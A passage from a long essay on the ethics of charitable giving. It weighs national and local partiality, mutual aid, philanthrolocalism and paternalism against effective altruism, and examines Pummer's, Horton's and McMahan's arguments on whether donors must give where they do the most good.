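Many people regard loyalty to one's country as a virtue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a clear case of partiality. The philosopher David Miller, who has given one of the best defences of this loyalty, argues that some relationships are valuable in themselves and that special duties are part of what makes them what they are. Two people who never gave each other's troubles any priority would hardly be friends. Miller thinks nationality can be a relationship of this kind, because members of a nation share a history, a public culture and institutions they have built together.

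An obvious objection to favouring compatriots is that we will never meet most of them. Thomas Hurka answers that partiality can rest on a history of doing good together, as when a country's citizens create a health service and pay for one another's treatment for decades. He concedes that such ties are weaker than those within a family. His account also explains why members of a criminal gang have no similar reason to favour one another, since their shared history is one of doing harm.

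Another defence of favouring compatriots starts from impartiality. Robert Goodin argues that everyone needs protection, and that people are better protected if each state takes charge of its own citizens, just as hospital patients are better looked after if each has a particular doctor. On this view, favouring compatriots is a sensible division of labour, and we have no deeper reason to care about them than about foreigners.

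Global inequality counts against both defences, but in different ways. Goodin accepts that when a state can't protect its people, everyone else is responsible for them. His argument therefore gives citizens of a rich country no reason to put themselves ahead of children whose government can't pay for malaria prevention.

Miller's argument faces what Samuel Scheffler calls the distributive objection. Suppose two rich people and one poor person start with equal claims on each other's help. The two rich people then form a valuable relationship, and each now has a special duty to the other. The poor person's claims are now relatively weaker, although she needs help most and did nothing to weaken them. National partiality has the same effect on a far larger scale. Hardly anyone chooses their nationality, and the economist Branko Milanovic has estimated that more than half of the worldwide variation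 in incomes depends on which country people live in and how that country distributes its income.

National ties may still create duties, but the objection shows that people who benefit from such ties can't just assume that those duties take precedence. Miller accepts part of this, since he thinks we owe some things to people everywhere, including respect for their basic human rights. If those things include protection from a disease as cheap to prevent as malaria, we may favour our compatriots only after we have done our share to provide it. The woman may also have met much of her duty to her compatriots through her taxes, since most rich countries spend well under 1 per cent of their national income on foreign aid.

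In September 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, set nationality against effective altruism more bluntly by posting a picture of President Trump with the caption "Americanism, not effective altruism". Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, links the post to a dispute over artificial intelligence. The chief executive of the AI company Anthropic had called for slower development, chip stocks had fallen, and Trump had attacked people who warn about AI. Earlier that year the department's head, Pete Hegseth, had spoken of "defective altruism" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions.

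Singer replied in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), which Suzi Jamil posted on his newsletter. He wrote that donations to charities assessed by evaluators such as GiveWell should save over 340,000 lives. He also complained about a White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", but he too thought it was the movement's work on AI that had angered the administration. Neither the slogan nor Singer's reply contains an argument about whether compatriots should come first, so the exchange adds little to the debate about giving.

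### How large a weight

Neither an order of love nor a theory of nationality specifies how much extra weight some people should get. But a donor who gives extra weight to people near her can work out how large that weight must be to justify giving near home. If a gift would do *N* units of good near home and *F* units far away, and she multiplies the near benefit by *w*, she should give near home only if *w* is greater than *F* ÷ *N*.

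| Gift near home | Alternative abroad | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a death for $50,000 (an invented price) | Preventing a death with nets for $5,500 | 9 |
| $1,000 for someone living on $15,000 a year | $1,000 for someone living on $500 | 17 |
| $1,000 for someone living on $50,000 a year | $1,000 for someone living on $500 | 55 |
| Training one guide dog | Operations that save 500 people from blindness | 500 or more |
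| Night nursing at the hospice | Preventing malaria deaths | 3,000 |

The two rows on cash use GiveWell's assumption that every doubling of income is worth the same. The guide-dog row uses the assumption that a dog helps a blind person no more than sight would.

Someone who counts her neighbours or compatriots double would still give abroad in every row. If she counted them ten times as much, her choice would change only in the first row. A weight of 55 would change her choice in three rows, or come close, but it would also commit her to saving one compatriot's life rather than the lives of fifty foreigners. Few people who believe in putting their country first would accept that if they could see the fifty people. Moderate partiality can tip the choice between gifts that do similar amounts of good, but it can't outweigh gaps as large as those between rich and poor countries.

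However, a single multiplier may be the wrong way to describe partiality. Consider a mother who spends $1,000 on her son's piano lessons instead of on malaria nets. If she were weighing benefits, she would have to count her son's thousands of times more than a stranger's. Yet she would miss a lesson to pull a stranger's child out of a pond, and would think it monstrous to let a hundred children drown to keep up his lessons. No single multiplier fits all these judgements. She may instead have a duty, or a permission, to give him a good childhood, and neither works by multiplying the value of benefits to him.

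The table refutes only the claim that benefits to nearby people count for somewhat more. If the woman owes something to the nurses, she still owes it in full even though $1,000 would do 3,000 times as much good elsewhere. But to use this reply she has to identify a debt, and living two miles away doesn't create one.

### How people judge impartial helpers

Psychologists have tested how people judge partial and impartial helpers, using far more participants than Unger's friends and students. *Biased Benevolence*, by Kyle Fiore Law, Dylan Campbell and Brendan Gaesser (2022), reports four studies in which participants judged helpers who had to choose between helping someone socially close and doing more good for someone socially distant. Participants found it less morally acceptable to help the distant person instead of the closer one. They also expected that choice to damage the helper's relationships,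 and in the third study they cooperated less with helpers who made it. The fourth study kept physical distance the same, and social distance still affected the judgements.

In five studies for *What We Owe to Family* (2020), Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young found that people admired someone who helped a stranger more than someone who helped a relative, as long as nobody else needed help. When the helper had to choose between the two, participants thought less of one who chose the stranger, unless the helper's role demanded impartiality, in which case they thought more of her. This fits the idea that relatives have a special claim to help, since helping them earns less praise than helping strangers and neglecting them earns more blame.

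Trust follows a similar pattern. In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), Jim Everett and three colleagues tested how people judge impartial and partial characters, in four studies with 2,086 participants. People preferred a friend or spouse who put those close to them first, but showed no such preference for a political leader. The preference was also weaker than their distrust of characters who would harm one person to save several. So effective altruists' impartiality may worry people less than utilitarianism's acceptance of such harm, which effective altruists reject.

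In a much larger experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, Everett and many colleagues (2021) presented 23,929 people in 22 countries with leaders who took different sides in moral dilemmas. One dilemma was whether a country that makes medicine should keep it for its own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good. Participants put more trust in leaders who favoured the impartial policy. This counts against the idea that ordinary people everywhere want their own nation to come first, though trusting a leader in an experiment is easier than giving up medicine.

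People may also distinguish what they should feel from what they should do, since giving money to one person leaves less for others, while feeling concern need not. In *Against Empathy Bias* (2021), Zoë Fowler, Law and Gaesser asked 604 people about the morality of empathy. Participants thought it better to feel more for someone close than for someone distant, but best of all to feel equally for both.

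None of this shows which gift is right. Majorities have been badly wrong about morality, as Unger's example of slaveholders shows. But the findings matter for arguments that rely on common intuitions. If most people disregard distance when a near and a far bystander can help equally well, Kamm can't claim that common sense supports her view. The findings also help predict consequences. A man who gives away the money his sister needs may lose her trust, and perhaps his friends' trust too, and an impartial calculation should include that loss.

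Many effective altruists treat the intuition that we should put those close to us first as a bias left by evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that cared for their offspring and allies, so we would feel that these people come first whether or not they do. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that they do. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek (2012) add that selection can't easily explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, since acting on it does little for one's own descendants. They conclude that this belief is more likely to come from reason.

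Partialists can reply that a belief may have an evolutionary cause and still be true. Evolution also explains why we think pain is bad, and a utilitarian can hardly give up that belief. Partialists can also argue from the value of relationships, as Miller and Scheffler do, instead of relying on a bare feeling. A biological account of parental love doesn't make the relationship between parent and child worthless.

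The evolutionary argument is a stronger objection to the idea that distance itself matters. Our ancestors could help only people they could reach, so they had no use for strong feelings about people thousands of miles away. That would explain why a distant death leaves us unmoved even if it matters just as much as a near one. Kamm's idea that we have a special responsibility for our surroundings is the main attempt to find a better reason than these feelings for thinking distance matters, but it doesn't explain why a donor's surroundings should end at the edge of her town.

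## Community: shared life, mutual aid and who decides

People may owe something to a hospice if they belong to the town that keeps it going, but not just because they live near it. Some goods exist only for people who take part in them. A man who sings in his village choir could pay a professional to take his place, and the concert would probably be better, but he would no longer be singing with his neighbours. The woman with $1,000 may see her gift in this way. The people of her town have looked after one another's dying parents for years, and now it is her turn to contribute. If she wants to take that turn, buying nets isn't a more efficient way to do it. Writers on both the left and the right have used this idea to argue against effective altruism.

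### Mutual aid and "relationship goods"

In *Solidarity Over Charity*, Pearlman (2023) recommends mutual aid, in which a network of people, usually living in the same area, offer, ask for and exchange money, goods, services and support. Anyone can give or receive help. A well-off pensioner may need someone to pick up a prescription, and a working-class member with a truck may help a middle-class one move house. In Pearlman's own network, a woman whose teenage daughter had died of cancer the year before wrote that she hadn't had her hair done since, and several members offered to help.

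Pearlman directs her argument only at effective altruists who believe they have a duty to do the most good, and mainly at the utilitarians among them. She doesn't object to people who give a tenth of their income to effective charities and also help out locally. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a duty to relieve human suffering, and they can fulfil it by partial or impartial means.
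2. Effective altruists rely on charity that runs one way, from rich donors to poor recipients who have no chance to give anything back.
3. Mutual aid runs in every direction, and so creates "relationship goods" such as community, solidarity and care.
4. Relationship goods are valuable in themselves, whatever else they lead to.
5. People who rank gifts by measurable results either ignore these goods or value them only as means.
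6. So a person may do her duty by giving to her own community, even if the same money would relieve more suffering abroad.

Pearlman thinks one-way charity from rich countries to Africa can do harm by encouraging the belief that Africans can't manage without outsiders. She wants donors to keep giving but to counteract this belief. To show that solidarity has value in itself, she compares it with friendship. Someone who wanted a friend's care only for what he could get out of it would be a poor friend, and she thinks effective altruists make the same mistake about community.

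Pearlman's claim that effective altruists can value community only as a means is the weakest part of her argument. People can count something as part of a good outcome and still value it for itself, as hedonists do with pleasure. MacAskill's definition doesn't specify what wellbeing consists of, so an effective altruist can hold that belonging to a community is part of a good life and include it in the total. Pearlman replies that nobody could measure the quality of someone's care or the degree of their solidarity. She may be right, but GiveWell's staff have tried to allow for things as hard to measure as grief, and an evaluator who left solidarity out would in effect value it at zero.

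Counting the value of relationships doesn't favour the hospice, however, because strangers have communities too. A child who dies of malaria leaves behind parents, friends and neighbours, so a bed net protects those relationships as well as the child. If everyone should want more solidarity, wherever it occurs, donors ought to pay for it where it costs least, which is probably not in the United States.

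Pearlman therefore needs a claim about *whose* relationships they are. A father has a reason to go to his daughter's birthday party, even if staying at work would let two colleagues go to their daughters' parties. He needn't think his daughter's party matters more than theirs. Similarly, a member of a network may have a reason to keep up her part in it that no outsider has. An impartial ranking of outcomes leaves this reason out, even if it measures solidarity perfectly, because the ranking doesn't depend on who is giving.

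One of Pearlman's cases doesn't quite fit this version of the argument. On a snowy day she meets John, a homeless man who tells her that the winter shelter won't open until 8.30 in the evening. She could spend $8 on a hot drink and a sandwich for him, or send it abroad to treat nine children for parasitic worms. Pearlman thinks that buying the meal is permissible and good, and that taking out her phone to donate the money instead would insult him. Most people would probably agree. But John was a stranger until that conversation, so the case is about how to treat a person one is talking to. A donor sitting at home doesn't insult anyone by choosing a charity abroad over a local one.

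In *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, Mouser (2023) argues that effective altruists should support mutual aid by their own standards. He thinks donors who look each year for the most cost-effective rescue are on a "firefighter's treadmill", saving one person after another without changing whatever endangers them all. People who help each other also learn to organise, as the black residents of Montgomery did when they shared lifts during their bus boycott. Mouser sees no conflict with impartiality, since someone can pay special attention to her own cousins without believing they matter more than other people's.

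Mouser doesn't estimate how likely local networks are to transform institutions, a gap his defence shares with most arguments for systemic change. He also admits that he couldn't show mutual aid to be better than every alternative. His defence is hard to reconcile with Pearlman's, too. She thinks that solidarity often fails to bring about institutional change, and that people who value it for its results value it for the wrong reasons.

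### Philanthrolocalism

Some conservatives reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Jeremy Beer presented a manifesto for "philanthrolocalism" at a meeting of Front Porch Republic, an American localist group. He defines it as a philosophy of giving that puts one's own place first, including its neighbours, churches, businesses, cultural institutions and natural surroundings. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also argued for it in *The Coming Showdown Between Philanthrolocalism and Effective Altruism*. *Philanthrolocalism vs. Effective Altruism* (Mitchell, 2014) includes excerpts from Schambra's piece for the group's readers.

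Schambra relies on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who studied American democracy in the 1830s. Tocqueville feared that people in a modern democracy would withdraw into making money, and he thought local associations drew them out again. To get a road paved or a drain laid, residents have to deal with neighbours whose views they find obscure or obnoxious, which teaches them to govern themselves. Schambra worries that these associations will decline if donors send their money to distant experts instead.

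Schambra agrees with effective altruists that donors should have to justify their ends as well as their means, and he complains that conservatives avoid arguing about what giving is for by appealing to "donor intent". He does not think a gift is fine just because it serves the donor's values. He would tell a donor in Ohio who loved a museum in Paris to give closer to home. Philanthrolocalism is therefore a rival to Berg's overall-effective giving, not a form of value-effective giving.

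Schambra cites a 2010 study by Hope Consulting as evidence that Americans already agree with him. It found that only 35 per cent of donors did any research, and only 3 per cent gave based on how charities compared in performance. The largest of the study's six donor groups, at 23 per cent, was the "repayers", who support organisations that have helped them or someone they love. The woman with $1,000 is one of them. Schambra calls this common sense, but the figures fit just as well with Berman and colleagues' finding that people treat charity partly as a matter of taste. The figures show that local loyalty is common, which even its critics accept.

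His argument about self-government is better, but it supports giving time more than giving money. A resident learns far more about democracy by joining the hospice's board and debating its decisions than by sending it a cheque, and she could still give her $1,000 abroad. Local associations need money to survive, so his argument gives some reason to fund them, but a hospice with plenty of donors can manage without her donation.

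Schambra adds that distant donors never see the harm they do. He cites the journalist Nina Munk, who spent a long time in African villages that the economist Jeffrey Sachs was trying to help. Sachs's office in New York received encouraging data, but Munk found new slums with barren clinics and open sewers. This discrepancy is a good reason to distrust a charity's reports about itself, but a weaker reason to give locally, since a donor who knows the local nurses may still not know what her money changes.

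He also warns that effective altruism leads towards Singer's view that parents may sometimes kill a disabled newborn and have a healthier child instead. That view depends on parts of Singer's utilitarianism that MacAskill and Berkey don't ask anyone to accept, especially the claim that no right can outweigh a greater total good.

### Bread and roses

Amy Schiller, a former fundraising consultant who now studies philanthropy, agrees with Schambra that effective altruists have too narrow an idea of what giving is for, though her politics are on the left. In an interview for Dartmouth's *Philanthropy for the Greater Good* (2023), she sums up her book *The Price of Humanity* in the slogan "Government for bread, philanthropy for roses". She argues that governments should meet basic needs, because people are entitled to this and shouldn't have to depend on what rich donors feel like doing. She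 thinks donors should pay for things that make life worth living, such as parks, libraries and museums, and open them to everyone.

Schiller also values giving together. When nobody would pay to install the Statue of Liberty, the newspaper publisher Joseph Pulitzer appealed to his mainly working-class readers, who raised over $100,000 and could then see the statue as partly their own. Schiller wants employers to pay a "giving wage", high enough for everyone to take part in philanthropy.

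The Philanthropist's *How philanthropy went wrong and how to fix it* quotes Schiller calling efficiency "a poison pill" because it measures humanity by survival instead of flourishing. In an interview with Sherman (2023), she goes further and says that effective altruists save lives so that people can go on producing wealth. GiveWell's weights don't support this claim, since they include a value for preventing the death of someone over 80, who is unlikely to produce much.

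Sherman raised the obvious objection that enjoying a park is less important than not dying of malaria. She also asked what would happen to hungry people if donors read the book and moved their money from food pantries to libraries. Schiller answered that the change should come in stages, starting with a fairer economy and stronger public services, and that in the meantime rich people should fund both political change and local institutions.

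This is a sensible answer for a rich country. But the woman can't vote for a government that will protect children in Nigeria from malaria, and a child who dies at two gets neither bread nor roses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary followers of Kant tend to think that philanthropy should complete the work of just institutions and temporarily repair the mistakes of unjust ones. Someone who accepts Schiller's division of labour could agree, and conclude that such repairs are urgent wherever governments fail to provide the bread.

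Schiller has a better example in Hull House, which Jane Addams founded in the slums of Chicago in the late nineteenth century. It provided 9,000 baths in one July, but it also welcomed working people as contributors to the neighbourhood's intellectual and cultural life. Like Hull House, the hospice does something that counts of life years don't measure, because its night nurses keep people company even though they don't save lives. An effective altruist can agree that this makes lives better, but then has to ask how much better and for how many people.

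### What people owe their towns

A stronger claim than that giving to one's community is good is that people *owe* it something. An associative duty is a duty owed to someone because of a shared relationship, such as family, friendship or citizenship. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that these duties arise from relationships that people have good reason to value for their own sake, because valuing a relationship in this way partly means seeing the other person as having a special claim on one's help. The duties don't depend on consent, since people can owe them to relatives they didn't choose, such as siblings.

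Scheffler doesn't restrict these duties to people who know each other, so a town could qualify. Pearlman, too, asks why partiality should stop with our children, when being a good neighbour can also be valuable in itself. But the case for a duty is weaker the less people have to do with each other. A sister who has lost her job can expect real sacrifices from her siblings. Members of a mutual aid network who have fed and driven one another for years can expect a good deal from each other. Two residents of a large city who share a council and a bus service can expect each other to pay taxes, obey local rules and contribute fairly to the things they both use.

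This suggests how much the woman might owe the hospice. Suppose it charges nobody, depends on donations, and receives about $150 from most families it has helped. If she gave nothing, she would be taking advantage of the other families. But fairness gives her a reason to give $150, not $1,000. If this debt is one of the constraints in MacAskill and Pummer's definition, she could set aside the $150 as she sets aside her rent, and spend the other $850 on nets.

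Someone who cares about community may find this too much like settling a bill, since a neighbour who works out her exact share and then stops hasn't quite understood neighbourliness. She has a reason to be more generous, which she can weigh against what the same money would do for children at risk of malaria, but she can't claim that she owes the extra.

### Who decides for the recipients

People who receive aid rarely have much say in it. Rubenstein believes that effective altruism unintentionally teaches its members that they can do the most good without listening to the people they want to help. In 2016 she could find no effort to connect members with activists or organisations based in poor countries, and most poor people have neither the time nor the money to join the movement. She tends to think this exclusion is objectionable in itself. It may also lead to mistakes, because trials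 are bad at detecting slow, diffuse effects, such as a change in relations between groups.

EA Forum's *Aid and paternalism* mentions attempts to bring recipients' moral values into such decisions, including a survey that GiveWell commissioned in Ghana and Kenya. Partly because of the answers, GiveWell gave more weight to preventing young children's deaths, but it decided how far to follow them.

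Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, argue that philanthropists should give people influence over decisions as well as take their interests into account. They discuss an HIV programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but deaths among children and pregnant women had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care, and complained that the foundation had excluded elected officials from its decisions.

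Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the foundation's work probably does far more good than harm, but they would still object to it as paternalistic if the people affected had no say. They define paternalism as trying to influence what someone does in a way that expresses a low opinion of her ability to choose or act well for herself, which doesn't require force. For example, rich parents might set up a trust that pays their grown-up children at 18, 30 and 45 only if the children meet certain conditions. The parents owe them nothing more, and the children are free to refuse and better off if they accept. The arrangement is still insulting because the parents are treating adults as if they couldn't run their own lives.

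The example is convincing, but an insult matters far less than a child's life. In *Benevolent giving and the problem of paternalism*, Saunders-Hastings (2019) accepts that donors must weigh respectful relations against the importance of promoting welfare. *Private virtues, public vices*, an exchange about her later book, presents her view as a reason to avoid and minimise paternalism, not a ban on it.

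Whether free nets are paternalistic depends on why a donor gives nets instead of money. If she thinks parents would waste the cash, she is insulting them. But she may prefer nets for reasons that don't imply parents choose badly. A charity can buy nets in bulk, for example, or she may want to protect young children, who can't choose for themselves.

Donors who want to avoid paternalism can give cash, but *Where should anti-paternalists donate?* points out that this does less good. At the time, a charity that supplied bed nets was about four times as cost-effective as cash, and a deworming charity about ten times. The gap has since narrowed, and by GiveWell's recent estimates, a donor who chooses cash gives up about half the benefit.

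Cash is only a partial answer because, as Mouser notes, recipients decide how to spend it but GiveDirectly still decides who gets it. Donors and recipients also never meet, so they don't form the relationships that Pearlman values. And a villager can't use $1,000 to buy a share in a working health service. Saunders-Hastings and Reich therefore also suggest sending gifts through democratic governments and putting community representatives on foundations' boards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tanasoca and Dryzek's proposal for forums where poor people would discuss possible donations and have a collective say in directing them.

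None of this gives the woman a reason to choose the hospice over nets. Saunders-Hastings and Reich allow donors wide discretion over whether and where to give, and object only to how some of them give. A local benefactor who insists on telling dying people how to spend their last weeks is as paternalistic as a foundation on another continent.

### The movement's own community

Effective altruists have their own community. Rubenstein observes that Giving What We Can deliberately encourages one among its members, partly to help them live on less. Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in November 2026, accuses the movement of now mainly serving this community. Davis reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to reducing long-term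 and existential risks, overwhelmingly from artificial intelligence, and about $150 million (18 per cent) went to global health and development. He argues that the money for AI safety supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a small, privileged group.

Davis's figures show what the grants were for, which supports his claim that the largest funder has moved away from global health. They don't establish the charge in his headline, because they don't show how many of the recipients belong to the movement. They also cover only one of the movement's grant-makers, and nearly half of Giving What We Can's pledge donations that year went to global health and wellbeing.

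Paying members of a community isn't the same as giving for their benefit, either. The hospice pays nurses who live in the town, but its purpose is to care for patients. The charge would be serious if grant-makers and researchers who know each other socially were judging each other's work too kindly. Effective altruists warn other donors about this bias, so they have good reason to let outsiders review their grants.

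### A school fund and a mutual aid network

Imagine a rich suburb where parents raise $1,000 a year for each pupil at the local school, enough to pay for a pottery studio and an orchestra. Thirty miles away, in a town whose factory has closed, 300 people run a mutual aid network on $30,000 a year. They deliver food, mend one another's cars and buy heaters for people living in tents.

The suburb has nearly everything that Pearlman, Schambra and Schiller value about community. The parents organise fairs together, look out for one another's children and learn to run a committee. They put their own place first, as Beer recommends, and an orchestra is certainly a rose. Yet the school in the next district has a leaking roof and no music teacher. When rich people give locally, the money stays with rich people. Scheffler's distributive objection applies here as much as to nations, because the families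 who gain a further claim on one another's help are those who already have the most.

Pearlman can still reject the school fund, because one of the questions she borrows from the activist Dean Spade is whether a project leaves out especially marginalised people. Schiller can object that the orchestra isn't open to everyone. Saunders-Hastings, in the Prindle Institute's *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), calls education a central case of donors influencing outcomes that citizens ought to control. These are good objections, but they appeal to need, justice and democracy. The suburb has plenty of shared life, but that isn't enough to make its fund a good use of money.

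The network does much better. Its members need the help and decide together what to do, and someone who receives a heater this winter may drive a neighbour to hospital next winter. But it lacks money. Pearlman's own network has had to limit requests for petrol cards and stop taking requests for rent. She also concedes that volunteers burn out and interest tends to fade after a crisis, even though disabled people need help all the time. If everyone gave only within their own town, the towns with the greatest need would have the least help available.

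Suppose a heater costs $300 and reduces the risk that someone in a tent will freeze to death by one percentage point. The network then spends $30,000 for each death it prevents, five to six times what it costs to prevent a death with nets. A member who buys the heater anyway can give a real reason, which is that these people have helped her and would do so again. That reason has to outweigh a far smaller gap than the 3,000-fold one between night nursing and malaria prevention.

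A parent from the suburb can't say the same. Pearlman would class a gift from her as charity, because it runs only one way. But she could give the network $10,000 and let its members decide how to use it. The gift wouldn't make her one of them, but it would strengthen their community and meet the objection to paternalism. She could do the same for a village in Kenya, where people also look after their neighbours and $10,000 would go much further.

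## Whether those who give must give where it does the most good

Most people would say that the woman with $1,000 may keep it or spend it on a sofa, and many would infer that she may also give it to any charity she likes. Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), estimates that about half of the 300 or more people he asked found this inference plausible. He disagrees, arguing that it is often wrong to give to a charity that does much less good than another, even when it would not be wrong to give nothing.

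A duty to give where it does the most good would be conditional, because it would bind only people who are going to give. MacAskill left such a duty out of his definition, so effective altruists can disagree about it. It matters most to people who reject utilitarianism, since Pummer grants them that people may often put their own interests first and that promoting the good is only one of the things that count.

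### Arm Donor

Pummer's main case is Arm Donor. One runaway train is heading for a stranger, and another is heading for a hundred strangers. A bystander can stop either train by putting her arm in its way, but she will lose the arm, and the tracks are too far apart for her to stop both. She may let everyone die, because losing an arm is such a large sacrifice. She may also give up her arm to save the hundred. But she seems to act wrongly if she gives it up to save the one and lets the hundred die.

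Pummer explains these judgements by what the bystander would have to sacrifice. If stopping a train only muddied her shoes, she would have to do it, so the loss of her arm must be what excuses her for standing by. But she loses the arm on either track, so the loss can't excuse her for choosing track A. He calls the resulting principle Avoid Gratuitous Worseness: it is wrong to do something much worse than another available act if the better act requires no greater sacrifice from the agent and all else is equal.

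People with very different moral views can accept this principle because it applies only when all else is equal, which rules out cases where the better act means killing someone or breaking a promise. The principle also doesn't require a complete ranking of charities. Pummer allows that there may be no best charity, only an "upper set" whose members are roughly equal or impossible to compare. A donor may then choose freely within the set, and goes wrong only by giving to a charity far below it.

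Pummer argues that owning the $1,000 doesn't entitle the woman to do whatever she likes with it. In his example, an owner could save a life by giving away $1,000, and she enjoys giving so much that she would be no worse off overall. If she refused, she would act wrongly even though the money was hers. Ownership therefore doesn't entitle people to let others die when saving them would leave the owner no worse off, and Pummer sees no reason why it should entitle people to save one person when they could save a hundred with the same money.

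### Horton's puzzle

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle about cases of this kind. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, discusses it in a version where two children face a deadly threat. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing both her arms, or save both children by making the same sacrifice. Horton's puzzle consists of three claims:

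1. She may save neither child.
2. It is wrong for her to save only one.
3. If she isn't going to save both, she ought to save neither.

The first two claims are plausible, and they seem to imply the third, because a person choosing between a permissible act and a wrong one should choose the permissible one. But the third is very hard to believe. If the passer-by dislikes one of the children and will never agree to save both, it would be absurd to advise her to let the other child die too. By the same reasoning, a donor who refuses to consider the best charities should keep her money instead of giving it to a decent one.

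Horton's solution depends on what the passer-by is willing to do. If she wouldn't give up her arms for anyone, she is permitted to save neither child. If she is willing to give them up for one child, she can't tell the other that her arms were too much to ask, so she ought to save both. If she won't save both, she should still save one rather than neither. So when she is willing to make the sacrifice, the first claim is false and the third no longer follows.

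Pummer sees two difficulties with this. Anyone who makes a sacrifice must have been willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who makes one ever does more than duty requires. Willingness also seems to be the wrong test. Two people might face the same choice and both walk away, one because she was truly willing to give up her arms but loved them too much in the end, the other without ever considering it. On Horton's view only the first acted wrongly, so the more selfish person is required to do less.

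Pummer accepts the first two claims but denies that the third follows from them. In his Hot Death case, a person can press one button that saves a hundred children, or a second that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops her into a pit of red-hot coals, where she will die in agony. She may refuse to press anything. Pressing the first button is wrong, because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. But if she won't press the second, nobody would conclude that she ought to let the hundred die. Pummer infers that a person who isn't going to do the best thing may do the next best thing or nothing.

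McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines a racist who could save either a white person alone or both that person and a black person, at the same great sacrifice, but who refuses to save anyone black. McMahan can't believe that morality would require the white person to die because of the racist's attitudes. He suggests that saving only the white person is wrong but not impermissible. The racist ought to do something else, but his act is better than saving no one, which is permissible. McMahan isn't confident that this view is coherent.

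| View | Saving neither child | Saving only one | What someone who won't save both should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice is free whenever helping is optional | Permissible | Permissible | Save one or neither |
| Utilitarianism | Wrong | Wrong | Save one |
| Horton, if she is willing to save one | Wrong | Wrong | Save one |
| Horton, if she is unwilling to save either | Permissible | Wrong | Save neither |
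| McMahan | Permissible | Wrong but not impermissible | Save one or neither |
| Pummer | Permissible | Wrong | Save one or neither |

Pummer's solution is the most convincing of these, because he explains what is wrong with saving only one child without treating it as worse than saving none. A donor who picks a poor charity has refused to do much more good at no extra cost, and a neighbour who gave nothing can't be accused of that. But she has still done more good than the neighbour, and nobody should advise her to give nothing instead.

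Some donors might stop giving if effective altruists told them that their gifts were wrong. Williams thought that Singer's 1972 argument would provoke "a defensive and resentful contraction of concern". Pummer replies that a claim can be true even if stating it has bad effects, and that these effects may be smaller than they seem. Suppose a hundred people support a charity that does a hundredth as much good as another. If two of them switch and the other ninety-eight stop giving, the total good doubles. But if the better charity does only twice as much good, more than half must switch for the total to rise when the rest stop giving. Crisp and Pummer (2020) accept that effective altruists would withhold information about cost-effectiveness if sharing it led people to make less cost-effective choices.

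### From arms to money

Few donors lose an arm. To apply the argument to charity, Pummer needs something like the following steps:

1. It is wrong to do much less good instead of much more when doing more costs the agent no more and all else is equal.
2. Some charities do much more good than others with the same money.
3. Many donors to the less effective charities could switch at no extra cost to themselves.
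4. So many of these donors act wrongly, even if they could permissibly have kept their money.

Pummer acknowledges that the second step is about averages. He assumes that large average differences between charities usually carry over to what one more gift would achieve, but calls this assumption debatable.

McMahan doubts whether cases of rescue resemble charity at all. His example is Leona Helmsley, an American hotel owner who left most of an estate worth between $3 billion and $8 billion to a trust whose stated purposes put the care of dogs first. In Horton's case, someone who saves both children also saves the child they would otherwise have saved alone. But if Helmsley had left her money to people, the dogs would have lost out, so her choice wasn't gratuitous in the way that saving only one of the two children is.

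Pummer answers with a version in which the passer-by can sacrifice her arms to save either one child or five other children. The one child loses out if she saves the five, but choosing the one still seems wrong. Someone who shares Taurek's doubts that the numbers count will disagree. For everyone else, this step looks sound when the beneficiaries are alike, though it doesn't settle how to compare dogs with people.

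McMahan's other doubt concerns whether the choice comes before or after the sacrifice. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes someone who runs into a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and carries out the bird. McMahan agrees that this is wrong, because the rescuer has already taken the risk when she chooses, so saving the child would require no further sacrifice. He then changes the example so that the child and the bird are behind different entrances, and the rescuer must choose before she takes any risk. In this case, he cannot explain why it would be wrong to go in for the bird. Most donors are in this second position, since they choose a charity and give up the money at the same moment.

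But the bystander in Arm Donor also chooses a track before she loses her arm. If saving the one instead of the hundred is wrong there, the order of events can't be the reason. McMahan himself finds it counterintuitive that the rescuer may choose the bird's entrance. His account also applies to the many wealthy Americans who pay into donor-advised funds. They give up the money permanently when they pay it in and recommend charities later, so they make the sacrifice before they choose. By McMahan's reasoning, only some other kind of substantial sacrifice could excuse them for choosing a much worse charity.

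Thomas Sinclair, a philosopher at Oxford, questions the comparison more deeply in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?* (2018). He calls defences like Pummer's "half-hearted" in their rejection of consequentialism, because they let people keep their money but otherwise judge acts by how much good they do. A more thorough rejection would start from what each person can claim from the agent, without assuming that different people's claims can be added up. Sinclair thinks an argument for effective giving could be built on this basis, but it would rely on extensive duties of rescue and might not always favour helping the larger number of people.

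*Effective altruism for everyone* (Horton and Pummer 2017) offers a principle meant to satisfy such people. A person has a claim to aid if she is badly enough off and the agent can help her enough, and it is wrong to make a sacrifice to satisfy one set of claims when the same sacrifice would satisfy a weightier set. This applies to a donor who picks the less effective of two malaria charities. It less clearly applies to a donor to an opera house, who isn't satisfying anyone's claim to aid. The opera donor may therefore escape a criticism that applies to the donor who tried to help the poor, which is an odd result.

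### Paying attention

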